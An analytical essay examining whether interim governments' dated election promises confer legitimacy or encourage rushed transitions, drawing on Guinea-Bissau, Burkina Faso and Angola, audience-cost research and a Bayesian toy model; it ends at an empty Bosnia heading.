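# Dated transition commitments: do they give interim authorities legitimacy or push them to rush?

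## Interim authorities, legitimacy and dated promises

A dated transition commitment is a public promise by an unelected interim government to hold elections and give up power by a stated date. In *Between Breakdown and the Ballot*, a report for the International Foundation for Electoral Systems, Buril (2026) counts at least a dozen countries under transitional rule at the end of 2025. Some scholars and practitioners think the date makes temporary rule acceptable to people who never voted for it, while others think it pushes a country into elections, constitutions and trials before it is ready.

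Most of this dispute arose in Guinea-Bissau within a single year. Soldiers seized power there on 26 November 2025, three days after a general election and before officials had announced the results. In December the junta published a charter for a one-year transition. International IDEA (2025) recorded that the charter barred the interim president and prime minister from standing in the elections at the end. ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, rejected the plan on 14 December and, according to International IDEA, threatened sanctions against anyone who obstructed a return to constitutional order.

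On 21 January 2026, Guinea-Bissau's transitional president, General Horta Inta-a, set elections for 6 December. Accounts of his decree differ. TRT World's *Guinea-Bissau's junta to hold general elections on December 6* (2026) and AP's report (2026) say he declared that the conditions for a free and fair vote already existed. Anews' *Guinea-Bissau sets presidential, legislative elections for Dec. 6* (2026) says those conditions were still to be "progressively put in place". ECOWAS had asked for a civilian government of six months to a year, and many observers saw the general's date as a way to prolong military rule, according to Kewoulo's *Guinée-Bissau : la junte ignore la feuille de route de la CEDEAO*.

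Ten days before the vote, Inta-a moved it to 26 November 2028. He wrote in the new decree that the technical, material and financial conditions were missing and that a vote without them could damage public confidence (ABC News, *Guinea-Bissau’s military junta postpones elections until 2028*, 2026). ECOWAS urged him to reconsider and offered to help shorten the timetable (Xinhua, *ECOWAS urges Guinea-Bissau to reconsider political transition extension*, 2026). The head of the African Union Commission asked for a time-bound road map with "clear and verifiable milestones" (Xinhua, *AU urges Guinea-Bissau to reconsider elections extension*, 2026).

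The general gave the same reason for the delay that critics of hurried elections give in other countries. The wording of a decree does not show whether a ruler who gives this reason sincerely wants a sound vote or wants two more years in office.

### Four types of interim government

An interim authority is a body that governs without a regular electoral mandate until a permanent government takes over. Specialists often define the term more narrowly. *Interim Governments* (2021), by the Institute for Integrated Transitions, which advises negotiators, excludes unelected governments that do not promise ordinary elections within a reasonable time. Shain and Berat's *Evening the Score* (1993) defines an interim government as one that has committed itself, at least in words, to free and competitive elections fairly soon. Forster's *Interim Governance Arrangements in Post-Conflict and Fragile Settings*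 (2020) lists a specified transitional period as one of the three main elements of such an arrangement, along with the governing bodies and the reforms they oversee.

These definitions make it hard to test whether promises help. If a government counts as interim only because it has promised elections, a set of interim governments will contain no clear case without a promise to compare the others with. The wider definition avoids this problem.

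*Between States* (Shain and Linz, 1995) sorts interim governments into four ideal types, a scheme Buril still uses. In an incumbent caretaker government, members of the outgoing elite manage the transition, as Adolfo Suárez did in Spain in 1976 and 1977. A revolutionary provisional government takes over after an uprising, a coup or a war brings down the old regime. Bangladesh had one from 2024 to 2026, when Muhammad Yunus governed after the fall of Sheikh Hasina. In a power-sharing government, rival parties or factions hold office together until the vote, as in Liberia from 2003 to 2006. In an international interim government, an outside body runs the country, as the United Nations did in East Timor from 1999 to 2002.

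The value of a promised date depends partly on the type of interim government. A caretaker government inherits the old laws, which helps it secure the obedience of police officers, soldiers and judges whatever they think of democracy, according to *The Role of Interim Governments*. A revolutionary government usually rules by decree and has neither an election nor the old legal order behind it, so a promise to hold elections may be most of what it can offer. Shain and Berat add that governments of this type are often reluctant to leave. Where factions share power, the date is part of a bargain, and each faction has reason to watch the others. In these three types, incumbents or oppositions compete for control of the state, as Shain, Linz and Berat (2012) observe in *The international interim government model revisited*, while in the international type, a United Nations administrator will not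 stand for election.

Real cases do not always fit one type. Guinea-Bissau's junta removed the sitting president, Umaro Sissoco Embaló, which looks like the coup form of the revolutionary type, but then chose one of his allies as interim president. Africa Daily's *G.Bissau junta says coup leader barred from running for president* reports that observers and the opposition suspected Embaló of arranging the takeover to stop a vote count he was losing. If they were right, the junta was closer to a caretaker government in disguise. The reasons for the coup remain unclear.

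### Two meanings of legitimacy, and two audiences

Buril describes legitimacy as people accepting that a power holder has the right to exert power. This is perceived legitimacy, and it can rest on the beliefs of those governed or of outside states. Polls can measure it, at least roughly. In Bangladesh, a survey during the transition found that 79 percent of respondents approved of the army, whose chief had promised to back the interim government for 18 months. That figure measures approval of one institution, which is close to, but not the same as, belief in the government's right to rule.

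An authority has justified legitimacy if it in fact has the right to rule by some moral or legal standard. Surveys can't settle whether it does, because people may accept a ruler out of fear or because they are misinformed, and they may turn against one who has a good claim.

*The Role of Interim Governments* states that all interim governments lack a democratic mandate until free and contested elections take place. Shain and Berat apply this point even to coalitions of incumbents and opposition that claim to represent the people. If this is correct, naming an election day cannot give an interim government the same right to rule as an elected one. At most, it supports the claim that the interim government may govern provisionally while it prepares the vote. Shain and Berat write of "conditional and temporary legitimacy", which they judge by whether the government carries out its promise.

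Judging legitimacy by law can lead to a different conclusion. In Bangladesh, Yunus's government asked the president to seek an opinion from the Supreme Court. The court ruled that the interim government was necessary, although legislators had removed the provisions for caretaker governments from the constitution years earlier. Such legality helps a government, but people can obey lawful orders without thinking that those who give them should be in power.

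Perceived legitimacy also varies with the audience. Foreign audiences such as ECOWAS and the African Union issue statements, so journalists can easily report their views. Opinion inside Guinea-Bissau is harder to observe, and the ECOWAS statements are no evidence of it. Paulino Quade, a lawyer who teaches at a university there, said in December 2025 that there was "room for doubt" about the promised length of the transition, since one should be careful with what soldiers say. His view alone is weak evidence of what the population thinks.

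Foreign support can weaken an interim government's legitimacy at home. Somalia's Transitional Federal Government survived from 2004 to 2012 with military support from Ethiopia and then the African Union. Experts whom Buril cites argue that this support sustained the government but hindered its legitimacy among Somalis. Similarly, a transition date that a junta announces to satisfy foreign donors could win their support while hurting its legitimacy at home, or it could have no domestic effect.

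### Dates, conditions and who sets them

A dated commitment is a public promise to complete a stated act by a stated date. A conditional commitment is a public promise to act once a stated condition is met, whatever the date. In July 2025, Mali's military ruler, Assimi Goïta, received a mandate that the authorities can renew "as many times as necessary until the country is pacified". Its wording is conditional, but Buril points out that the authorities gave no measurable indicator of peace. Nobody can tell when the condition is met, so it is doubtful that the authorities have promised anything.

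Negotiators often combine a time limit with conditions for extending it. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the parties to the 2002 Pretoria Agreement set a time limit and allowed a six-month extension, renewable once. Extending the transition required problems specifically linked to organising the elections, a recommendation from the electoral commission and a reasoned joint decision by both houses of parliament. De Groof, in *The Features of Transitional Governance Today*, contrasts this with Iraq, where the transitional law of 2004 ruled out any amendment that would lengthen the transition. IFIT recommends something like the Congolese approach, advising the parties to agree at the start on the grounds for any extension so that a delay will not look like an arbitrary power grab. It gives 6 to 18 months as the typical term outside power-sharing accords.

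Most transitions need more than one date. A road map is a published sequence of steps leading to a transfer of power, usually with a date for each. The steps may include voter registration, a new electoral law, a draft constitution and the vote itself.

Who chose the date also matters. Inta-a both set and changed his by decree. South Sudan's timetable grew out of a 2018 peace agreement, and political leaders agreed to extend the transition by two years, moving the first elections since independence from December 2024 to 22 December 2026 (Xinhua's *South Sudan sets Dec. 22 date for first post-independence elections* (2026)). Burundi's limits also came from a peace agreement, and in May 2005 the United Nations Security Council called on the transitional authorities to keep strictly to the timetable. Outside bodies sometimes accept delays, however. After an earlier coup in Guinea-Bissau, a May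 2012 pact set a twelve-month transition, and in February 2013 ECOWAS endorsed an extension.

A commitment device is an arrangement that makes it harder for someone to break their own promise later. Merely announcing a transition date is a weak one, since breaking the promise brings only embarrassment. Donors and courts can strengthen it. In Burkina Faso in 2014 and 2015, an international support group that included the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund helped to tie financial aid to progress on the transition road map. In Libya, parliament prolonged the transition through an amendment in March 2014, and the Supreme Court held the amendment unconstitutional that November.

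The common rule that interim leaders may not stand in the next election is harder to classify. It removes one motive for rigging the vote, but it may also give leaders a reason to delay the election, since they are certain to lose office if it happens on time.

### Announcing a date, choosing an early one and keeping it

Arguments about transition deadlines often conflate three variables that can vary separately: whether an authority announces a date, how early the date is, and whether the authority keeps it. Guinea-Bissau's junta announced a date about a year after its coup, which ECOWAS thought too late, and then did not keep it. Romania's National Salvation Front, which took power in December 1989, held its election so soon that the opposition complained that new parties had no time to gain strength and experience. The Front's candidate won 85 percent of the vote. Nicaragua's revolutionary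 junta, which took power in 1979, put elections off until 1985. Shain and Berat criticise both governments, and a preference for early or late elections alone would not explain why.

How soon the promised date falls affects sequencing, the order in which a country holds elections, builds institutions, and carries out disarmament and justice measures. Forster describes four tracks of a transition (political, security, constitutional and economic) and notes that deadlock on one can stall the others. Once election day is fixed, negotiators have to decide which other tasks must come before it and which can wait for an elected government.

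Rush means doing a task too quickly to do it well because a date is near. When South Sudan's election commission announced the December date in June 2026, its chair asked the government to amend the electoral laws quickly and said that voter registration would follow a compressed schedule. A short registration period is rush only if the deadline makes the voter rolls worse. Lack of money, insecurity or bad faith can also ruin the rolls, with or without a deadline.

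People often use evidence about one of the three variables to argue about another. Suppose a researcher finds that countries that hold elections soon after a civil war return to fighting more often than those that vote later. This is evidence about early dates, but it isn't an argument against announcing dates, because the countries that voted later may have announced theirs too.

The leader of Haiti's transitional council promised elections for November 2025. The head of the electoral council then said that a vote before February 2026 was impossible, and a later calendar scheduled the two rounds for August and December 2026. Buril reports that the postponements have left people sceptical that the elections will happen. This suggests that missing a date damages trust, and perhaps that setting an unrealistic one does too, but it doesn't show how Haitians would have judged a council that named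 no date.

A government that holds its election on the promised day may have had more money, better security or a more cooperative opposition than one that postpones, and those advantages, rather than the promise, could explain a calm aftermath. The length of the timetable also matters. Forster warns against timetables so short and inflexible that the authorities have to breach them, and against ones so long that momentum and public support fade. Setting an early date can therefore cause the authorities to miss it, which is a reason to measure the length of the timetable separately from whether the date was met.

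Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make similar promises. A dated safety goal is a safety measure that an AI developer publicly says it aims to complete by a stated date. The measure could be stronger protection against model theft or a better test for dangerous behaviour. The AI company Anthropic has published a roadmap of such goals. Someone might compare such a company with an interim government because its managers are also not elected by the public, make decisions with large consequences for other people, and promise to finish protective work by a certain date.

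## The case that a public date gives an interim authority legitimacy

Shain and Linz (1995), in *Conclusions*, a chapter of *Between States*, call democracy a regime "whose legitimacy stems primarily from the electoral procedure". The leaders of an interim government have no mandate from a past election, but people who favour dated commitments think these leaders can draw authority from a future one. On this view, citizens put up with decrees from people they never chose because they expect to choose someone else soon, so the election needs a set date.

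According to *The Role of Interim Governments*, a takeover by legal means helps bring about a peaceful transfer of power, provided that the interim administration intends to let the winners of the election take office. Nobody can observe that intention, but a public date is one of the few pieces of evidence about it that citizens can check. The same article quotes the African National Congress, which was then negotiating the end of apartheid in South Africa and wanted "a transitional authority, with a limited life span" to prepare the country for a democratic constitution.

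This kind of authority is limited. IFIT describes the minimum mandate as keeping the country running and preparing ordinary elections, and advises interim governments to be cautious about policies that would bind an elected successor. Someone could therefore accept a dated promise as a good reason to obey the interim government's budget but deny that the government has the right to redesign the courts.

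### What practitioners advise

Buril reasons that the public cannot vote out interim leaders, so the leaders have to convince people of their right to govern in other ways, such as serving a defined term. She advises them to negotiate a realistic term at the start, after asking officials and election experts how long the preparations take. They should then tell the public why they need that long and what they will do with the time, preferably alongside party leaders, security chiefs and other respected figures. She accepts IFIT's typical term of 6 to 18 months but wants governments to avoid extensions where possible, because people may suspect a power grab and are sometimes arguably right. IFIT adds that it often helps to appoint leaders who agree not to hold political office afterwards, which brings "extra legitimacy".

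This advice rests more on experience than on measurement. Buril drew on existing literature, IFES programmes and interviews with current and former colleagues, and looked for specific measures that people credited with success. IFIT used expert interviews and a literature review. Neither method can show how often dated transitions fail, or how the successful governments would have fared without a date. The case therefore depends on whether there are good reasons to expect a date to change what people do.

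### Losers, monitors and rivals

A party outside the interim government has less reason to fight it if the government will last a year than if it may last ten, because the party can wait and campaign. Hervé Ouattara, an activist in Burkina Faso, said the opposition parties there in 2014 "wanted to wait for free and transparent elections to get credibility". A party that loses the election should also have less reason to fight, as long as it expects another one.

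Two cases from the 1990s show where this reasoning fails. *Short-Lived Institutions for Long-Lasting Peace* (Strasheim 2014) describes how the Angolan rebel movement UNITA, which had no seats in the interim government, kept voter registration officials out of its districts. When its leader lost the 1992 presidential election, UNITA went back to war. In Cambodia, Hun Sen's party lost the 1993 election but still controlled the security services, and it forced its way into the new government. Both countries held their elections, but setting a date could not make up for the losers having kept the means to overturn the result.

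Dates also help outsiders monitor a government. If it promised to begin voter registration in March and has not begun by May, outsiders can see months before election day that it has missed a commitment. They could never show that a promise to hold elections "soon" had been broken. Buril wants milestones that observers can measure, such as the release of political prisoners, the repeal of censorship laws and the accreditation of election observers.

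A time limit can also give judges a standard by which to end an open-ended delay, as it did in Pakistan in 2023. Pakistani law requires an election within 90 days of the National Assembly's dissolution. Days before it left, the outgoing government approved a new census, which meant redrawing the voting districts, and the election commission said this would take months. The Supreme Court made the commission and the president negotiate a date, and they settled on 8 February 2024, roughly three months past the limit.

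A third advantage is that everyone can plan for the same day. Parties know when they must have candidates and money ready, donors know when to send equipment, and soldiers know how long they are expected to wait. The date may matter even more to people who would protest if the ruler stayed on. Protesting alone is dangerous, so each person would rather go out when others do. A missed date marks the moment when the ruler has overstayed, which his opponents might otherwise never agree on. How far ahead the date should be is a separate question. IFIT, citing Egypt in 2011, says that opposition groups need time to prepare for competitive politics.

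### Raising the cost of staying

Political scientists have studied broken public promises mostly in international crises. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, James Fearon (1994) argued that a leader who publicly threatens another country and then backs down suffers political damage at home that a leader who made no threat avoids. He called this damage an audience cost. Bluffing is politically riskier for leaders who face a strong domestic audience, so foreign governments have more reason to believe their threats.

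The idea applies fairly directly to interim rulers. Suppose a ruler values staying in power at *V* and would lose *C* by breaking a public promise to leave. A date changes his decision only if *C* is greater than *V*, so a ruler who badly wants to stay will not leave merely to avoid embarrassment.

In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Michael Tomz (2007) used survey experiments to test whether audience costs exist. Some Americans read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict, and others read about a president who threatened to intervene and then did not. The outcome abroad was the same, but respondents disapproved more of the president who made the empty threat.

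Later work suggests that the effect is smaller or less reliable. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, argued that leaders usually avoid threats too clear to back out of, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. Marc Trachtenberg (2012), in *Audience Costs*, examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs had decided them. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision*, found that a president who backs down loses less public support if he says new information changed his mind. This last finding weakens the case for relying on dates, because a ruler who postpones an election nearly always gives a reason.

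A more basic problem with applying this research to juntas and transitional councils is that Tomz's respondents were judging an elected president, whom voters could punish. An interim ruler faces no voters until the election he might postpone. Jessica Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that many authoritarian leaders still face an audience of officers and party elites who can remove them. For an interim ruler, the audience might be his own army, his coalition partners, crowds in the capital or foreign lenders. Where none of these would punish him, *C* is close to zero.

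### A toy example

Some invented numbers show how much an announcement should change people's minds. Imagine 100 interim rulers, of whom 50 intend to leave and 50 intend to stay. Citizens cannot tell which kind they have, so they start with a belief of 50 percent that theirs will leave. Of the 50 who intend to leave, 90 percent announce a date, which makes 45. Bayes' rule gives the belief that citizens should hold after an announcement:

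P(leaver | announces) = P(announces | leaver) × P(leaver) / P(announces)

If announcing a date carries little risk, many rulers who intend to stay will also announce one. Suppose 30 of the 50 who intend to stay do so, along with 45 who mean to leave. Belief that a ruler who announces a date will leave then rises only to 45/75, or 60 percent. If breaking the promise would seriously harm a ruler, and only 10 of the 50 risk it, belief rises to 45/55, or 82 percent.

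Suppose that leavers miss their dates 30 percent of the time, because of floods, fighting or lack of money, and that stayers miss theirs 90 percent of the time. In the case where a date is easy to announce, 13.5 of the 45 leavers and 27 of the 30 stayers miss it. After a missed date, the belief that an authority is a leaver falls to 13.5/40.5, or 33 percent, lower than before any announcement.

| What the ruler does | Belief that he will leave, if a broken promise is cheap | Belief that he will leave, if a broken promise is costly |
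|---|---|---|
| Names no date | 20% | 11% |
| Announces a date | 60% | 82% |
| Announces a date and misses it | 33% | 60% |
| Announces a date and keeps it | 91% | 97% |

The top row helps explain why so many juntas name a date. Silence looks bad, so even a ruler who intends to stay has a motive to announce one. The more such rulers do, the less an announcement raises belief that a ruler will leave. If every ruler announced a date, that belief would stay at 50 percent.

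Announcements also do not raise average trust in interim rulers. In the low-*C* case, citizens see a 60 percent chance that each of 75 rulers will leave and a 20 percent chance for each of the other 25, so the average is still 50 percent. The announcement helps citizens tell the rulers apart, but no more rulers will leave than before. A date can increase that number only by changing what some rulers do, which depends on the size of *C*.

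Sincere rulers can also lose credibility by setting an impossible date. In the case where a promise is easy to make, belief that such a ruler will leave ends up at 33 percent, the same as for a ruler who never meant to go. This supports Buril's insistence on a realistic term. The example measures only whether people believe a ruler will leave. They may believe it and still reject him because he took power by force.

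### A ruler who controls the calendar

The obvious objection is that a ruler risks almost nothing by announcing a date if he decides when elections happen. He can name a day, enjoy a year of recognition and aid, and then postpone, as Guinea-Bissau's junta did ten days before its vote. It helps little that people stop believing him afterwards, because he has already had the recognition and aid. If he appoints the election commission, he can even have someone else declare the date impossible.

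Supporters of dated commitments reply that outsiders can punish a ruler who misses the date. Regional organisations can suspend the country, lenders can withhold money, and neighbours can freeze the ruler's bank accounts. The date gives them a shared standard for acting together.

Buril sees a weakness in this reply. Donors who have spent heavily on a transition may be reluctant to stop funding it, because that seems to waste what they have achieved. She calls this a sunk-cost fallacy and argues that credible threats to stop support could be more effective. If the ruler knows the donors will hesitate, their threats do little to change *C*.

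### Burkina Faso, 2014 and 2015

Burkina Faso is a good example for supporters of outside enforcement. President Blaise Compaoré had ruled for 27 years when he tried to lift the term limit that stopped him from running again. Protesters set fire to the parliament on 30 October 2014. He resigned the next day, and the army then took charge. In the communiqué of its *Peace and Security Council 465th Meeting* (2014), the African Union gave the soldiers two weeks to hand power to civilians, and threatened to suspend the country and sanction anyone who obstructed the handover. ECOWAS was calling for restraint over sanctions at the time, according to ISS's *Popular ousting of Compaoré not considered contrary to AU norms* (2014).

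In the talks that followed, the two main disputes were how long the transition should last and whether a soldier or a civilian should lead it (Bertrand, 2021, *Mobilization, Negotiation, and Transition in Burkina Faso*). Political parties wanted three to six months, enough to organise elections, while civil society groups wanted longer to push through reforms. The charter they signed on 16 November set a one-year transition. It also barred the transitional president, his ministers and the head of the interim parliament from standing in the 2015 elections. A civilian, Michel Kafando, became transitional president.

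Two days after the signing, the African Union dropped the measures it had planned. Its communiqué, *Peace and Security Council 468th Meeting* (2014), welcomed the charter's promise of elections "within a maximum of one year", along with the restored constitution and the civilian president. The army was not due to hand over power until 21 November, slightly after the two weeks ran out, and the African Union did not object. The election deadline clearly helped to win acceptance abroad, but it came as part of a package, so its separate effect is impossible to determine. The UN's political chief later praised Kafando for his determination to organise elections on the charter's timeline, according to UN News' *International community ‘will not tolerate’ obstacles to Burkina Faso transition*.

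An international support group, GISAT-BF, then monitored the transition. The African Union, ECOWAS and the United Nations led the group, and its members included the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). At its *Inaugural Meeting of International Follow-up and Support Group for the Transition* (2015), the group reminded the authorities that the transition would end on 17 November 2015. It agreed to meet at least every two months, with a local branch meeting every two weeks. The chronology in JusticeInfo's *Burkina Faso, From Compaoré's fall to military coup* (2015) shows that Kafando soon set general elections for 11 October. By June, according to GISAT-BF's *Conclusions of the Third Meeting of the International Follow-up and Support Group* (2015), the authorities had made progress in revising the voter register, and the group was pressing them for a final election budget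 and a detailed operational plan.

In the documents from 2015, aid seems less closely tied to the road map than Buril describes. At its first meeting, GISAT-BF called for scrupulous respect for the charter and encouraged lenders to increase their aid, but it did not make aid conditional on respect for the charter. In the Government of Burkina Faso's *Letter of Intent* (2015) to the IMF, the finance minister promised free elections in October while asking for more money. The performance criteria he reported on concerned domestic financing, foreign debt and arrears.

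According to the same letter, the elections would cost 54 billion CFA francs. The government had budgeted 25 billion and asked its partners for the remaining 29 billion. Donors who pay for the vote also remove one of the most common excuses for delay, which makes a delay stronger evidence that a ruler is insincere. If fewer sincere rulers in the toy example missed their dates, say 10 percent instead of 30, a missed date would lower belief in a ruler's sincerity from 60 percent to 14 percent.

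The hardest test came on 16 September 2015, less than four weeks before the vote, when Compaoré's old presidential guard took Kafando and his prime minister hostage. Crowds in the capital demanded their release and elections on 11 October as scheduled, according to Crisis Group's *Burkina Faso's Troubled Legacy of Dictatorship* (2015). The African Union suspended the country at its *Peace and Security Council 544th Meeting* (2015). It gave the guard 96 hours to restore the government before travel bans and asset freezes took effect automatically, and announced talks on cutting the coup leaders off from the regional central bank. ECOWAS mediators proposed immunity for the plotters, which activists rejected, but on 22 September the ECOWAS heads of state demanded the government's unconditional return. By then the regular army had entered the capital, and the guard surrendered.

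Buril reports that GISAT-BF's pressure and its coordination with local groups have been credited with defeating the coup. Bertrand gives more credit to the protesters, who blocked roads, went on strike and gathered outside barracks to urge the army to act. In her account, the transition drew much of its legitimacy from the protesters. She notes that the charter contained no clear road map, and that protesters kept influence over the government by other means, forcing out two ministers and getting legislators' pay halved. If she is right, the date was useful mainly as a demand people could unite around, and the interim government might have been popular even with a vaguer date.

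The election took place on 29 November, seven weeks late and twelve days after the transition was supposed to end. Bertrand reports that it won wide praise as the freest in the country's history, and the runner-up quickly conceded. Nobody punished Kafando for the delay, whose cause was plain to everyone. The threats of 2014 and 2015 were aimed at soldiers who might block the transition, so the case is good evidence that outsiders can help protect a dated transition from its enemies. It is weaker evidence that they can make an unwilling interim ruler leave, because Kafando did not try to stay.

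After a coup in September 2022, Burkina Faso's new ruler, Captain Ibrahim Traoré, promised to honour an agreement with ECOWAS to hand power to an elected civilian government by July 2024, according to the United States Institute of Peace. His charter, like Kafando's, barred him from running for office. At the end of 2025, Buril still counted the country among those with consecutive or ever-extending transitions. Traoré commanded the soldiers himself, and foreign governments had greatly reduced their involvement after 2015. He also had a reason for delay that Kafando never had, a war with jihadist groups, so weaker enforcement may not fully explain the delay.

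## The case that a public date makes people rush

Critics of dated commitments worry that interim rulers will hold an election on the promised date even if two armies are still in the field or half the voters are refugees, whereas supporters worry mainly about missed dates. Most of the critics' arguments come from the 1990s, when the United Nations and Western governments helped end several civil wars by persuading both sides to accept an early vote.

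In *At War's End*, Roland Paris (2004) studied the peacebuilding missions that international organisations launched between 1989 and 1999. The peacebuilders generally introduced elections and market reforms as fast as they could, expecting both to calm the country. Paris agrees that established democracies tend to be peaceful, but he objects to introducing elections and markets before building institutions. Both work by competition, and a country just out of a civil war has no reliable police, courts or parties to keep that competition from turning violent. Under his alternative, "institutionalization before liberalization", peacebuilders would first get an administration working, restrain incitement in the media and write election rules that reward candidates for appealing across factions. They would hold the vote only when moderate parties exist and somebody can enforce the result.

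In *Democratization and the Danger of War* (1995) and the book *Electing to Fight* (2005), Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder explain why the competition turns violent. They start with politicians who suddenly need mass support after years of ruling without it, and who have no party programme and often a bad record. Warning the public about an enemy, whether a neighbouring state or another ethnic group, is an easy way for them to win votes, and a rival who disputes the warning looks like a traitor. Rivals therefore tend to outbid each other with such warnings. A state that has just begun to democratise usually lacks the strong courts, parties and newspapers that would check these claims and punish the worst of them.

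Mansfield and Snyder's original evidence concerned wars between states, so it does not directly cover countries recovering from civil war. Snyder extended the argument to those countries, partly in work with the political scientist Dawn Brancati. *A Not So Great Awakening* (Snyder, Brancati and Mansfield 2015) combined early elections, weak institutions and violence in one argument. Thomas Carothers has replied that autocrats who postpone elections seldom build the missing institutions in the meantime.

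Both theories count against early elections, but neither gives a reason to avoid announcing a late one.

### Who wants an early vote

Negotiators keep agreeing to early elections despite the apparent danger. In *Rushing to the Polls*, Brancati and Snyder (2011) built a statistical model of how the dates are set. They observe that since the Cold War, civil wars have increasingly ended in settlements brokered by outside powers, which press for early elections. Foreign governments want to leave, and an election gives them a government to hand the country to and a date to bring their soldiers home. But these outsiders, they add, sometimes lower the risk of war by sending peacekeepers, building institutions and arranging for rivals to share power.

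The combatants have their own reasons to want an early vote. The side that is ahead wants to hold it before losing its lead. A commander who has just won a war is well known and has an organisation in every district, and each month of delay gives rivals time to found parties and voters time to see how he governs. The weaker side may also agree to an early vote if it can keep its soldiers, because then it can go back to fighting if it loses.

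Brancati and Snyder's later article, *Time to Kill*, links early elections to renewed war. But if outsiders tend to demand early votes after wars that ended in a stalemate, some of those countries might have returned to war regardless of when they voted. That is one reason to study the causes of early elections before their effects.

### How an early date could do harm

The most serious danger is that a losing candidate with an army can reject the result. Suppose he values the presidency at 100 and a place in opposition at 20. If his intact army gives him a 40 percent chance of winning a war, and he expects losses from the war equal to 10, fighting is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30, so he fights. If he has disbanded half the army and his chance has fallen to 20 percent, fighting is worth only 10, so he goes into opposition. He would also accept defeat with his army intact if a guaranteed ministry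 raised the value of losing from 20 to 35. The election date affects this calculation only by changing how many soldiers he still has on polling day.

A second danger is that an early election favours armed movements. A party needs branches, vehicles, money and a way to reach voters, and after a civil war the armed movements may be the only organisations that have them. According to the Kofi Annan Foundation's *Elections and Peacebuilding*, research suggests that very early elections entrench wartime combatants and parties built around one person. The research also suggests that such parties are more likely than parties with policy programmes to undermine democracy once in power.

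Officials may also skip technical steps. If a proper voter register takes six months and the election is three months away, they will use an old list or a crude one. However, the Kofi Annan Foundation notes that some researchers think even flawed elections get politicians and voters used to democratic routines, and that losers have often accepted results from technically imperfect votes. Lakhdar Brahimi, a United Nations envoy, said in 2004 that Iraq should vote "as early as possible, but not earlier than possible". That advice does little to settle the dispute, because few people on either side would disagree with it.

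The last danger is that negotiators leave the hard questions to the final hours. *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining*, by Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker (1988), reports four laboratory experiments on this habit. Pairs of strangers, communicating only by computer, had to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gave its holder a 1 percent chance of winning a cash prize. The two players' prizes could differ in size, so an equal split of the tickets was not always an equal split of the expected money, and each player could call a different division fair. Pairs that failed to agree within roughly ten minutes got nothing.

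More than a third of the agreements came in the last 30 seconds, and a minority of pairs ran out of time. When the experimenters varied the conditions, the terms of the agreements changed much more than their timing did. Court cases also tend to settle late. In one sample in Gerald Williams's *Legal Negotiation and Settlement* (1983), 70 percent of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 percent on the day itself.

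Bargainers have reason to wait, because waiting does them little harm until the deadline, and conceding early may mean conceding more than they needed to. If politicians behave the same way, a later deadline would postpone the last-minute bargaining without preventing it, which is a problem for critics who simply want later dates.

The experiments do not show that deals made close to a deadline are worse. *Bargaining Under Time Pressure in an Experimental Ultimatum Game* (Sutter, Kocher and Strauss, 2003) found that people who had to answer quickly rejected about 60 percent of offers, against 20 percent without time pressure, but the difference vanished when they played again. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (Stuhlmacher et al., 1998) reviewed many experiments and found that people mostly concede and cooperate more when time is short. But splitting lottery tickets requires no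 drafting or proofreading, while an election law or a constitution can contain mistakes that nobody had time to notice. Iraq's politicians were still amending their draft constitution days before the referendum of October 2005.

### Angola, September 1992

Critics of early elections cite Angola more than any other case. Its government, run by the MPLA party, had been fighting the rebel movement UNITA since 1975. In May 1991 the two sides signed the Bicesse Accords in Portugal. According to a United Nations document, they expected to hold general elections between September and November 1992. UNITA, whose leader Jonas Savimbi expected to win, had pressed for a vote within about a year, while the government had wanted to wait much longer.

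The government announced the election timetable at the start of April 1992 and UNITA accepted it within days, according to press reports listed in *Electoral/Political Party Reform*, part of the University of Notre Dame's Peace Accords Matrix, a database of peace agreements. Voting would take place on 29 and 30 September, in the first month of the period the two sides had agreed on.

The accords required both sides to finish merging their armies into one new force by election day. Less than three weeks before the vote, The Independent reported that 1,500 of a planned 40,000 soldiers had joined the new army, with another 8,000 trained and ready. Demobilisation, the release of the remaining soldiers into civilian life, was also behind schedule. According to one pre-election count in Peace Accords Matrix's *Demobilization*, the government had released 54,737 soldiers, 45 percent of its troops,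 and UNITA 7,257, or 24 percent.

Demobilization sped up as polling day approached. Both sides formally dissolved their armies in the last days before the vote, and by 7 October the government had released 96,620 soldiers, about 80 percent of its forces. UNITA released a much smaller share, and those men took up arms again after the election.

The election itself went well. *Portuguese mediation and the peace talks* reports that the ceasefire had held, apart from some significant clashes that summer, and that most observers thought the voting exemplary. Turnout was above 91 percent. Observers in IFES's *Angola Presidential and Legislative Elections, September 29-30 1992* called the vote successful, and the United Nations found it generally free and fair. President José Eduardo dos Santos won 49.56 percent and Savimbi 40.07 percent, according to Wikipedia's *1992 Angolan general election*.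 Neither had a majority, so a second round was due, but it was not held. UNITA left the new army on 5 October, fighting resumed that month, and by December press reports put about three quarters of Angola's territory under UNITA's control (Peace Accords Matrix's *Ceasefire*). The Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted at least 2,321 battle deaths in 1992.

Angola therefore supports the critics' first fear but offers little evidence for the others. Savimbi rejected the election result because he disliked it and still had an army, and few observers blamed the war on bad ballots or hasty drafting.

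It is less clear that the date was at fault. Sixteen months passed between the accords and the vote, which is within the 6 to 18 months that IFIT gives as typical. UNITA kept most of its soldiers throughout, and the two sides did much of the demobilising in the final weeks before the election, so they might have started later if the date had been later.

The United Nations had also sent only about 350 military observers, who were unarmed and could only report violations. Africa Portal's *Background To The Angola Crisis* (2023) says that Namibia had ten times as many peacekeepers in 1989, and that diplomats were already complaining about the shortage of observers in May 1992. Margaret Anstee, who headed the mission, later compared her job to flying a jumbo jet with enough fuel for a small propeller plane. The United Nations appointed her only in February 1992, when half the transition was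 over.

It made matters worse that the winner of the presidency would control the army, the oil revenue and most appointments, while the accords guaranteed the loser nothing comparable. In terms of the invented numbers, opposition was worth little to Savimbi and his chances in a war were good. A delay would have helped only if somebody had used it to make opposition worth more to him or to reduce his chances in a war.

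### Bosnia, September 1996

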